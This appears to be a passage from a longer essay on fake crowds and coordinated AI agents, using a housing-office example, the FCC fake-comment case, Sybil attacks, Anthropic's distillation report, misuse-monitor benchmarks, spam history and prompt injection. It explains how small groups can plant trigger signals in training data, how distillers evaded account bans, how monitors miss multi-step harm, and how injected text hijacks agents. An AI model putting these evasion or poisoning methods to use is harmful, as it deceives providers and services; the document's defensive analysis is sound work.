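A housing office has to know how many people the agents represent before it can ask the agents to take turns. Suppose 300 complaints about one landlord arrive in one morning. They might come from 300 members of a tenants' union who agreed to complain together, or from one rival of the landlord who opened 300 accounts. The office should investigate every complaint in the first case and reject them all in the second, but the complaints may look the same.

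### How a campaign reaches thousands of agents

Campaigns have long given supporters a template letter to sign, and an office can group identical letters and answer them together. With agents, a tenants' union could instead circulate a one-paragraph prompt telling each member's agent to complain about the heating, using the member's own lease and emails. Each letter would be different and have the right address and dates, so if 300 members took part, the office would have to read 300 letters separately.

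The union could also offer an add-on, a package of instructions and tools that members install in their agents once. If the union changes the instructions on Sunday evening, every agent with the add-on can use the new version on Monday morning. This gives the union some of an operator's influence over the agents, although it may have no contract with the provider. Its mistakes also spread, so if the instructions cite a repealed law, all 300 letters will cite it too.

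A deceptive campaign can work in much the same way. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg" propaganda, in which AI drafts and translates many versions of a message and real people choose, edit and post them. Because these people have established accounts and local knowledge, a centrally supported campaign looks like spontaneous opinion. To tell the union's campaign from a deceptive one, the office would need to know whether the members really have cold flats and whether they agreed to send the letters.

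### How small a group can steer a learning system

Coordinated users can also influence a model through its training data. Suppose the housing office trains a model on past complaints to predict which new ones are urgent. One tenant's complaint among 25,000 makes almost no difference, but a group of tenants can coordinate their complaints to teach the model an association.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large the group has to be. Its members add a signal that hardly anyone else uses, such as an unusual symbol, to their own data and pair it with the label they want. If the model makes the best possible predictions from its data, the share of cases in which the symbol later produces that label, S, is at least

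S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

where α is the group's share of the data, ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that other data points to a different label. If one in 10,000 other records contains the symbol and Δ is 1, a group with only 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. The group can be so small because it has to outnumber only the other people who use the symbol.

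Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, training a language model on 25,000 of them to recognize skills such as web development. When the group could change both the text and the skill label, it reliably steered the model by altering well under 0.5% of the training data (125 résumés). When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model listed the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. The tenants, too, can change only the text, because the office decides which past complaints count as urgent.

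Groups like this often fail to form because people who stay out share the benefit. In a simple model from the same paper, a person joins if S − c > γ × S, where S is the benefit, c is the cost of joining, and γ is the share of the benefit that outsiders get anyway. If outsiders get half the benefit and joining costs 0.3, on a scale where complete success is worth 1, a person joins only if S is above 0.6. If an agent does the work and lowers the cost to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.1. Agents that lower the cost of joining could therefore help many more groups get started.

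Hardt and colleagues regard such coordination as legitimate, although the techniques resemble the ones attackers use to corrupt training data. Its effects on other people vary. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), listeners who coordinate changes to their playlists can make lesser-known artists more visible while largely preserving other users' recommendations. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions research on how a group could raise prices on ride-hailing platforms, which would help drivers at passengers' expense.

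The result depends on the number of résumés, though, not the number of people, so one person who can submit 125 invented résumés has as much power over the model as 125 freelancers working together.

### Why a service cannot rule out fake users

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that no large system can rule out a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many users, without a trusted source of identities. A computer on a network can detect only identities, such as accounts or cryptographic keys, not the people or machines behind them. To find out whether two identities belong to different parties, it can check with a trusted authority, test them itself, or rely on other users to vouch for them.

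A test has to be a task that one party could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard computing puzzle within a minute, but that the weakest honest user can still do. If that user has an old phone and the attacker has 1,000 times as much computing power, the attacker can pose as 1,000 users. The service also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pose as one user after another without limit.

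Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs five accepted accounts to vouch for it, an attacker who controls five can vouch for any number of fake ones. Even an attacker with no accepted accounts and only an ordinary user's resources can create many identities if honest users test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 honest users, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five and get 2,000 accepted.

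A system could therefore do without an authority only if all users had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all identities at the same time, and the number of vouches required to accept an identity exceeded the number of dishonest parties. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

Douceur's paper is about networks without a central operator. An AI provider or a housing office controls its own sign-up page, but it still depends on someone else, such as a bank, a phone company or a government, to establish who is signing up. If it accepts any working email address, one person can open an account for each address they have. Douceur warned that systems often depend on an outside authority without their designers noticing, so an unrelated change can weaken them. One storage network identified its members partly by their internet addresses, and a privacy proposal for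 the address system would have removed much of that protection. The authority must also give each person exactly one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure this. It is especially hard without recording who everyone is.

Sybil attacks still take effort. Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" opens with a remark by Judith Donath that people can have "as many electronic personas" as they have time and energy to create. Keeping 300 fake tenants plausible by answering emails and sending reminders, at ten minutes each per week, takes 50 hours a week, and agents could do nearly all of that work.

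### Twenty-two million comments

The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, which had barred internet companies from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster service. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

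| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown, with many addresses outside the United States | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The 19-year-old posed as millions of people, which is a plain Sybil attack. The industry campaign was supposed to coordinate real supporters. It hired lead generators, companies that collect the contact details of potential customers, to recruit them. The lead generators instead copied real people's names and addresses from information they already had and falsely said that these people had agreed to join. One used stolen information that had been posted online.

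Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. According to internal documents, the campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

The office did not classify the other four million or so comments as fake, but that does not mean it confirmed they were genuine. Many presumably came from real people, some of them through organized campaigns. The fake comments outnumbered them by more than four to one and were split almost evenly between the two sides, so the totals were a very poor measure of public opinion.

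Farrell and Schneier's *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* argued that investigators had detected the fake comments because they were relatively crude, and that AI could produce genuine-seeming ones in similar numbers. A later case in California shows how hard it can be to tell whether comments are genuine. In June 2025, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. An agenda item usually attracts a handful of comments. This one drew more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises AI help with writing messages, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

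CiviClick's chief executive said that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them wrote in, which is believable. But when the authority's staff asked a small sample of senders to confirm their comments, only five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorized messages would be about 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 messages. To estimate that share to within five percentage points, the staff would have needed about 400 replies.

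The board rejected the fees seven to five. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many to object to the cost. It is unclear how the campaign used AI. Canary Media reports that environmental and health advocates have asked officials to investigate whether the opposition was largely fake.

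### What AI swarms might do

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that AI could make fake crowds far more convincing. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message, but a swarm's agents could join a local group, chat about football for months and then start to express doubts about an election.

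Most of the paper is a forecast, and it describes the harms as depending on how platforms and governments respond. The table compares three of its forecasts with the closest evidence.

| Forecast | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Thousands of AI personas make a minority view look like a consensus | In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which people ran, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout |
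| Agents test huge numbers of messages and spread the ones that work | One state-backed campaign produced more articles after adopting AI, with no detected loss of credibility |
| Fabricated text enters the training data of future AI models | The pro-Russian "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit, apparently for the programs that collect such data |

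In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation: people who use AI to write, sets of fake personas that people direct, agents that adapt a campaign with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own goals. They consider the fourth speculative and expect campaigns that combine people with AI to come before fully autonomous ones. AI models' weak performance in many African languages may hold back automated campaigns in those languages, but it also makes automated moderation less reliable.

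Whether swarms would change many minds depends partly on why the Russian campaign had no detectable effect. If it was limited by the cost and slowness of human labor, AI could remove that limit. If people are hard to persuade through social media, better fake accounts may not help much. Language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies, which supports the first explanation, but participants in those studies had agreed to read what the model wrote. A housing office is easier to fool than an electorate, since 300 fake tenants can distort its decisions without changing anyone's views, as long as the office believes they are real.

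### The accounts that copied Claude

Fake users can also target an AI provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, which Anthropic did not offer commercially in China. The companies used resellers that controlled large networks of accounts and replaced any account Anthropic banned.

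Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is roughly 670 per account, or about 11 a day if spread over two months. That is normal for someone who uses an assistant at work. Some accounts were much busier. Anthropic counted "hundreds" of accounts in Moonshot's campaign, so if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
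|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. Details attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical traces of the systems it used, and timing that fit its published product plans |

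Individually, the prompts looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, a request thousands of real analysts might make. The pattern was visible only across accounts, where variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all targeting one narrow ability. A real analyst's requests are more varied and also include things like help with a presentation or a difficult email.

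The other signals came from how the operators ran so many accounts. Opening an account is easier than getting a new payment card, so someone with hundreds of accounts is likely to reuse cards. Software that divides work evenly among accounts makes them start and stop together, which accounts run by separate people rarely do. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

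In response, Anthropic built tools that detect coordinated activity across accounts and attempts to extract Claude's step-by-step reasoning. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudulent accounts had exploited most often, so real students and small companies now face stricter checks too. Anthropic also began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

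The report is good evidence that a provider can find some large campaigns by comparing accounts. It is weaker evidence about how many campaigns a provider misses, because it covers only those Anthropic found. One reseller mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts to make detection harder. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, but the report describes the evidence without including the underlying records.

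### Comparing accounts without reading everything

A provider can look for such patterns by grouping conversations by topic while hiding the details, which is faster and much less intrusive than having employees read them. Anthropic's Clio was an early system of this kind. In a simple version, a model summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and addresses. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title such as "complaints about heating". An analyst sees only the titles and sizes of groups above a minimum size, such as 1,000 accounts.

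The minimum group size protects privacy because a small group's title could identify its members. If only two people in a town discuss a rare disease, even a general title may identify them. But the same minimum would hide the landlord's rival with 300 accounts. If the provider lowers the minimum to 100, it can find the rival, along with many small groups of innocent people. To act on a group, the provider has to identify its accounts, which ends the privacy protection for everyone in it, including people it wrongly suspected.

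A provider can then link accounts by looking for shared payment cards, internet addresses, schedules and wording. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, but a combination can be strong evidence that one actor controls the accounts. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of ordinary users with similar interests for every group that one actor controls. Suppose also that shared cards are 50 times as common in the single-actor groups, synchronized timing is 20 times as common and repetitive prompts are 10 times as common. If these features occur independently within each kind of group, a group with all three has about a 91% chance of being controlled by one actor.

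The calculation works only if the features occur independently among ordinary users. They occur together in a university class that shares a subscription, an assignment and a deadline. They would also occur together in a tenants' union that pays for its members' agents and asks them to act on Monday morning.

Comparing accounts within one company can still miss attackers who use several companies' services, like the one behind the intrusion into Mexican government systems. If providers share indicators such as suspicious internet addresses, one company's discovery can help the others. In the distillation case, Anthropic identified some of the actors with help from other companies that had seen them on their own platforms. But sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a library's address, people who use its computers might lose access to every major AI service within a day,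 without knowing which company to appeal to.

### How well monitors recognize harm over several messages

People can also divide harmful work into parts that look harmless one at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether AI monitors can recognize the combined task as harmful. The benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated transcripts of agents at work, including harmless ones and some in which the agent refuses. Each harmful transcript has a marked window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. A flag before the window interrupts someone whose agent has not yet done anything harmful, and a flag after it comes too late.

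Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. Within that limit, most flagged 78% to 96% of the conversations in which harm was spread over several requests. But the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them, and almost all the other flags came too early. A monitor that read the full history and judged the agent's latest action caught 94% of the harmful conversations, but at most 43% at the right time. Many early flags were on preparatory steps that did not directly cause harm.

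Monitors on most models also mistakenly flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent was about to refuse the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a form of surveillance and warn against treating the high detection rates as proof that these systems are ready for real traffic.

The monitors could well perform worse in real use. One small model wrote nearly all of the agents' messages in the benchmark, and the main tests did not include people trying to evade the monitors. The 10% limit is also generous, because a large provider would struggle to review a tenth of its harmless conversations. Each test covered a single conversation, so the benchmark did not measure how well a monitor could recognize harm spread over several accounts, let alone several providers.

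### What the provider and the office can each see

Even a better monitor can't use information that the provider running it doesn't have. Suppose the landlord's rival divides the 300 invented complaints among three providers, with 100 accounts at each. In the first cold week of the year, 100 people asking for help with a heating complaint would not stand out at any of the providers, and only the housing office would receive all 300 complaints.

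| | Each provider | Housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions given to the agents | Its own users' only | No |
| Payment details and account activity | Its own users' only | No |
| Complaints sent through other providers | No | Yes |
| Whether a flat is really cold | No | Yes, if an inspector visits |

In the last row, the office has the advantage that it can find out whether a complaint is true without knowing who sent it. If 30% of the 300 complaints are invented, inspecting ten of the flats at random has about a 97% chance of exposing at least one invented complaint. The air pollution authority in California could not check its comments this way because they were opinions. A service that counts opinions has to know that each one comes from a different person who really holds it.

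Providers could fill part of the gap by telling the office, without revealing any names, that the 300 complaints came from 290 separately paid accounts, or from four payment cards. All three providers would have to take part, and they would need a way to detect when the same card was used with more than one of them. Even then, 290 payment cards would not prove that there were 290 tenants.

### When protest looks like fraud

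A well-organized group of real people can produce the same signals as a fake crowd. Members of a tenants' union may use the same prompt, write about the same landlord, act at the same hour and have subscriptions that the union bought with one card. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that AI coordination is hard to distinguish from real grassroots activity, which often comes in bursts. They add that attackers could train swarms to imitate such activity. As the imitations improve, a detector will either miss more of them or flag more real campaigns.

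One recommendation is that monitoring focus on whether accounts are authentic and independent, so that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. This protects unpopular views but not organized ones, because union members and the supporters of a charity or political party are authentic but deliberately not independent.

The case for some monitoring is strong because fake campaigns also harm real ones. In the net neutrality debate, millions of possibly genuine comments were lost among the fakes. If 200 union members complain on the same morning as 300 fake tenants, officials who suspect fraud may ignore them all. But the damage from a false alarm is hard to undo when timing matters. If a provider suspends the union's accounts on Monday morning and restores them on Tuesday, the members will still have missed their protest.

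Governments may also misuse the power to decide what counts as abuse. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that officials could use badly designed monitoring rules to punish selected platforms, and that requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Governments run some of the deceptive campaigns themselves. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues recount that during Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior, and the authorities then blocked Facebook.

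A provider can reduce these risks by treating coordination as a reason to look more closely and suspending accounts only when it has evidence of false identity. It could ask a sample of the accounts to confirm that separate people control them, and leave the accounts working in the meantime. This would let some fraud through for a few days, which is acceptable for heating complaints that an inspector can check, but not for an attack on a hospital. The provider should also be careful about what it tells the receiving service. If the tenants are protesting against the city, the housing office has a legitimate reason to ask how many separate people complained, but the city could use a list of everyone who used the union's prompt to identify its critics.

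## How spam was contained

Email was plagued by floods of messages and fake senders long before AI agents existed. Anyone could write to anyone else for almost nothing, and one sender could pose as thousands. By mid-2004, an average user received about 80 spam emails a day and 45 legitimate ones, according to estimates in Laurie and Clayton's *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004). Spammers sent roughly 47 billion messages a day that year and, by another estimate, more than 120 billion a day in 2008. But people kept using email because mail services learned to hide most of the spam from them, so spam became a permanent expense instead of a threat to email itself.

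### What one spam email earns

A spammer's average profit per message is

profit = r × m − c

where r is the response rate (the share of messages that lead to a sale), m is the spammer's margin on a sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. A filter lowers r, blocking payments lowers m, and charging for messages raises c.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured r by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam. Storm's operators sent orders to these computers through intermediary machines, and the researchers ran eight of them. They altered the orders in transit so that the spam linked to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's site, which could not take card details. They counted each visitor who reached the purchase page as a sale.

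Over 26 days, the pharmacy campaign sent almost 350 million emails. About 10,500 visitors came to the site, and 28 of them reached the purchase page, one for every 12 million emails. Their orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers' machines handled only about 1.5% of Storm's output, so the whole network may have sold about $9,500 worth of pills on an active day.

If the pharmacy gave the spammer half of each sale, r × m was about $4 per million emails. Senders for hire reportedly charged nearly $80 per million, about 20 times as much. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably advertising for themselves, and that their profits might be thin enough for new defenses to reduce them seriously. One campaign with 28 sales can't establish a typical response rate for spam, but even a rate ten times higher would not have covered the $80.

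The tenant seeking compensation for a cold flat expected $40 from one complaint, about ten million times what Storm's owners could expect from one email. Defenses that work by eliminating a tiny profit will therefore have little effect on most requests from agents.

### Filters that learn

The first big improvement came from filters that learn from examples. A simple filter counts how often each word appears in messages that users have marked as spam and in messages they have kept. Suppose "pills" is 100 times as common in spam, while "boiler" is 20 times as common in legitimate mail. With 80 spam emails for every 45 legitimate ones, the odds that a message containing both words is spam are 80/45 × 100/20, or about 9 to 1. The counts change as users mark more messages, so the filter adapts without anyone writing a new rule.

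Laurie and Clayton reported that by 2004 the best commercial filters let through only about 6 spam emails for every 100 legitimate ones. For the average user, that meant about 3 spam emails a day instead of 80. Spammers responded by automatically varying the wording of each message and sending even more spam, so mail servers had more to process even though filters protected readers.

AI makes varied wording much easier to produce. The security company Barracuda worked with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago to estimate how much spam AI writes. To train their detectors, they assumed that people had written nearly all email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could then treat any older email that a detector flagged as a false alarm. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, AI had written 51%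 of spam. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment, the share was 14%.

The AI-written emails were more formal than those written by people and had fewer mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency. Attackers seemed to be testing some of them against each other as variants of one message. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, said AI-written spam was not something to panic over "yet" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The study covered only emails that Barracuda had already identified as malicious or unsolicited, so it shows that filters still catch a great deal of AI-written spam but not how much they miss.

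Tests have produced conflicting results on how well spam filters catch AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or other data. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Gmail's filter missed 11 phishing emails in a test of 1,200 messages. After an AI model reworded the phishing emails, the filter missed 117. Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to several services. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through. The two Gmail results differ too much for wording alone to explain. Real filters also consider who sent a message, so results may depend heavily on the accounts the testers used.

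AI can also raise the response rate. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which emails that a model had tailored to each person using web searches got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. If personalization had also tripled Storm's sales, its owners would have earned $12 per million emails instead of $4. That would not cover the cost of personalization, which would be $1,000 per million emails even at a tenth of a cent each. But a fraud that takes $5,000 from one recipient in 100,000 earns $50,000 per million emails, so it could easily cover that cost.

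Content filtering is the spam defense that transfers least well to agents. It depends on differences between wanted and unwanted messages, and those are shrinking even in email. Cloudflare, which filters mail for companies, describes persistent attacks that imitate ordinary sales pitches. Invented complaints about a landlord may read just like real ones, and tenants with genuine complaints want the office to read them even when it is overloaded.

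### Judging the sender

Mail services also learned to judge senders by their past behavior. A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam, often to trap mailboxes that no honest sender would write to. Kanich and colleagues tracked one blocklist that contained 4 to 6 million addresses at a time. Most of the domains that Storm targeted accepted fewer emails from an infected computer after it appeared on the list, but many small domains seemed to have no effective protection. A typical infected computer also went on and off the list five times, often because of apparent glitches.

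A record of past behavior is of little use if a spammer can borrow someone else's name. Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line, and mail services gradually adopted three standards to fix this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as a city's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against a key published by the domain.
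- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask other services to reject messages that fail.

Spammers can pass all three checks with a domain of their own. Authentication still helps because it ties a domain's good or bad record to its owner and makes it hard for a stranger to send mail under that domain's name.

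In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require all three standards from bulk senders, which Google defined as anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders also have to let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages. The complaint limit works even if spam and legitimate mail read exactly alike, because it relies on how recipients react.

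Authentication and reputation could transfer well to agents. A provider could sign each request its agents send, and the housing office could record how many complaints from each provider turn out to be false. If inspectors find that 2% of one provider's complaints are invented and 30% of another's, they can check more of the second provider's complaints. That provider would have a reason to remove its dishonest users, although its honest users would wait longer in the meantime.

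The limit on spam complaints would be harder to copy. A person may decide that any email is unwanted, but an office that owes tenants a repair should not be able to mark their repair requests as spam. The office would have to count only requests it had shown to be false or abusive. None of this would help with 5,000 honest tenants in the first cold week of the year, since each could have a perfect record.

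### Following the money

Most spam defenses dealt with delivery. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied everything that had to happen after someone clicked a link. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and placed more than 100 orders with the shops they led to.

One email advertised Viagra through a site called Pharmacy Express. The site's domain came from a Russian registrar, a company that sells web addresses. A machine in China directed visitors to a web server in Brazil, and the payment page was on a server in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan received the money, and ten days later the order arrived from India. Spammers usually ran none of this. Businesses called affiliate programs supplied the shop, handled payment and delivery, and paid the spammers a commission of 30% to 50%.

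The researchers looked for the part of this chain that would be hardest to replace.

| Part of the chain | How concentrated it was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar supplied almost 40% of the advertised domains | A new name could cost less than $1 |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of other hosts, some for $30 a month |
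| Banks | Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks |

Companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting soon began to target the banks. They placed test orders to find out which bank received the money and then complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed the affiliate programs' payment accounts for two years and compared what happened when an account stopped working after a complaint with what happened when one stopped working without a complaint.

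| Next orders from the same program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually forced a program to change banks but rarely ended its sales. Changing banks was expensive because banks held back part of a risky merchant's revenue for months, and a program that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

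Complaints worked best when they were persistent. In November 2011, Microsoft began complaining about accounts used to sell counterfeit software, according to slides by Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies. It pursued every program selling the software and each new account a program opened, and 90% of the programs closed. Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough and had less effect, though one pharmacy advertiser wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

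The surviving programs adapted. Some phoned first-time customers to screen out investigators, or asked for a scan of a driver's license, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders then went through. Two programs that sold software dropped the products of the company that was complaining, so it had no grounds to complain. Others disguised their sales, including one that routed payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Payment companies that served such sellers later shared blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to a talk by McCoy (2016).

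Sellers could also ask for Bitcoin, but most customers did not switch to it. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of a service that attacked websites for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal, customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to start paying in Bitcoin.

Payment controls could work against agents used to get money. If the landlord's rival also claimed $200 in compensation for each of the 300 fake tenants, the housing office could refuse to send more than one payment to the same bank account. But this wouldn't help if the rival only wanted to harm the landlord. Payment controls also give payment companies power over trade that may be legal. Levchenko and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether selling the advertised goods was illegal in the banks' home countries.

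### Charging for every message

Another idea was to charge for email. At one cent per message, honest senders would have paid $91 billion a year, according to Laurie and Clayton's slides on their 2004 paper. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed an alternative that required no payment, known as proof of work, in which the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle for each message.

In hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a trial number, and runs the result through a function that produces a random-looking string of ones and zeros. It tries new numbers until the string starts with enough zeros. Finding a string that starts with 20 zeros takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer by running the function once.

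Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer needed about $2 a day from each computer, half for costs and half for income. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per email, the highest price spammers had charged, 2,000 emails a day would be enough. To keep a computer from sending that many, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds. The average computer not used for spam sent about 60 emails a day, so it would spend 43 minutes a day on puzzles, or almost three hours if it was four times slower than the spammer's.

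But many spammers used other people's infected computers and paid nothing for them. With a million infected machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, which required puzzles that took 346 seconds each. The average honest computer would then spend nearly six hours a day solving them. Many honest senders also sent far more than the average, and Laurie and Clayton concluded from a large British internet provider's records that puzzles this hard would stop a significant number of them.

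The first calculation now looks too pessimistic, because Laurie and Clayton assumed about three sales per 100,000 emails, roughly 370 times the rate Kanich and colleagues later measured. At $4 of revenue per million emails, a spammer paying $1 a day for each computer would lose money if every puzzle took more than about a third of a second. But Storm's operators used infected computers and didn't pay for them, so the second calculation still applies. According to an article on the internet industry site CircleID, Dwork agreed that infected machines had made the idea unusable for email. The blog Shostack + Friends (2009) added that honest senders increasingly used phones, which solve puzzles slowly, while spammers had hijacked powerful servers.

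Adam Back, who invented hashcash, objected that senders could be required to solve a puzzle only the first time they wrote to someone. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the numbers but would introduce many complications.

Puzzles returned in 2025 as a defense against AI crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects adopted, makes a visitor's browser solve a hashcash-style puzzle before loading a page. It stopped many crawlers that could not run the puzzle's code. But in August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some crawlers could now solve the puzzles.

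Puzzles cost too little to stop a crawler that can solve them. If a puzzle takes one second and computing costs two cents an hour, solving a million puzzles costs about $6. Puzzles would be even less useful against tenants' agents. At the same rate, a puzzle would have to occupy a computer for 2,000 hours, or almost three months, to deter a tenant who expects $40 from a complaint.

### The honest senders who paid

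Much of the burden of containing spam fell on people who never sent any. *Next-Generation Phishing* reports that Gmail's filter flagged 27 legitimate emails along with the phishing. Small, independent mail servers were especially affected because they had no track record. According to the CircleID article, a computer sending email for the first time is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. Mail services that distrust every newcomer are therefore usually right, but up to one newcomer in twenty may be a charity or a hobbyist setting up a server.

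Google can spread the work of authentication over more than a billion users, while a hobbyist who runs a mail server has to do it alone and may have nobody to call when messages disappear. Moving to a large provider solves this for the hobbyist but leaves fewer companies deciding whose mail gets through.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computer could end up in the same position. If the housing office trusted only requests signed by a few large providers, a tenant with a self-hosted agent might never get a reply about the heating.

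In the *Spamalytics* test, Hotmail refused most of Storm's emails on arrival, while Gmail accepted many and moved them to the junk folder. Refusal is better for an honest sender because it notifies the sender's server that the message failed. If the housing office has to turn an agent away, it should therefore tell the agent so and give a phone number, so that the tenant does not wait for a repair that nobody has scheduled.

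## Hijacked agents and the lessons of botnets

The Storm botnet sent spam from computers without their owners' knowledge. Outsiders can hijack AI agents and misuse them in the same way. If a tenant's hijacked agent starts sending made-up complaints to the housing office, suspending the tenant punishes a victim and leaves the culprit free to use someone else's agent.

### How an outsider takes control

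The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a website. The model receives the user's request and the website's text as one stream of words and can mistake the website's text for instructions. OpenAI has acknowledged that such attacks may never disappear completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

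An attacker can also publish a malicious add-on, which an agent treats as part of its own setup once the user installs it. Or the attacker can steal the password or digital key that identifies the agent to a service. With either one, the attacker doesn't have to fool the model, because the service will accept any request that includes it.

Some agents are much more dangerous than others when hijacked. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, cites the "lethal trifecta" described by the security researcher Simon Willison: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outsiders. A tenant's complaint agent has all three if it can search the tenant's email, read replies from strangers and write to anyone. If it could write only to the housing office, text planted in a reply could not make it email the tenant's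 bank details to a stranger.

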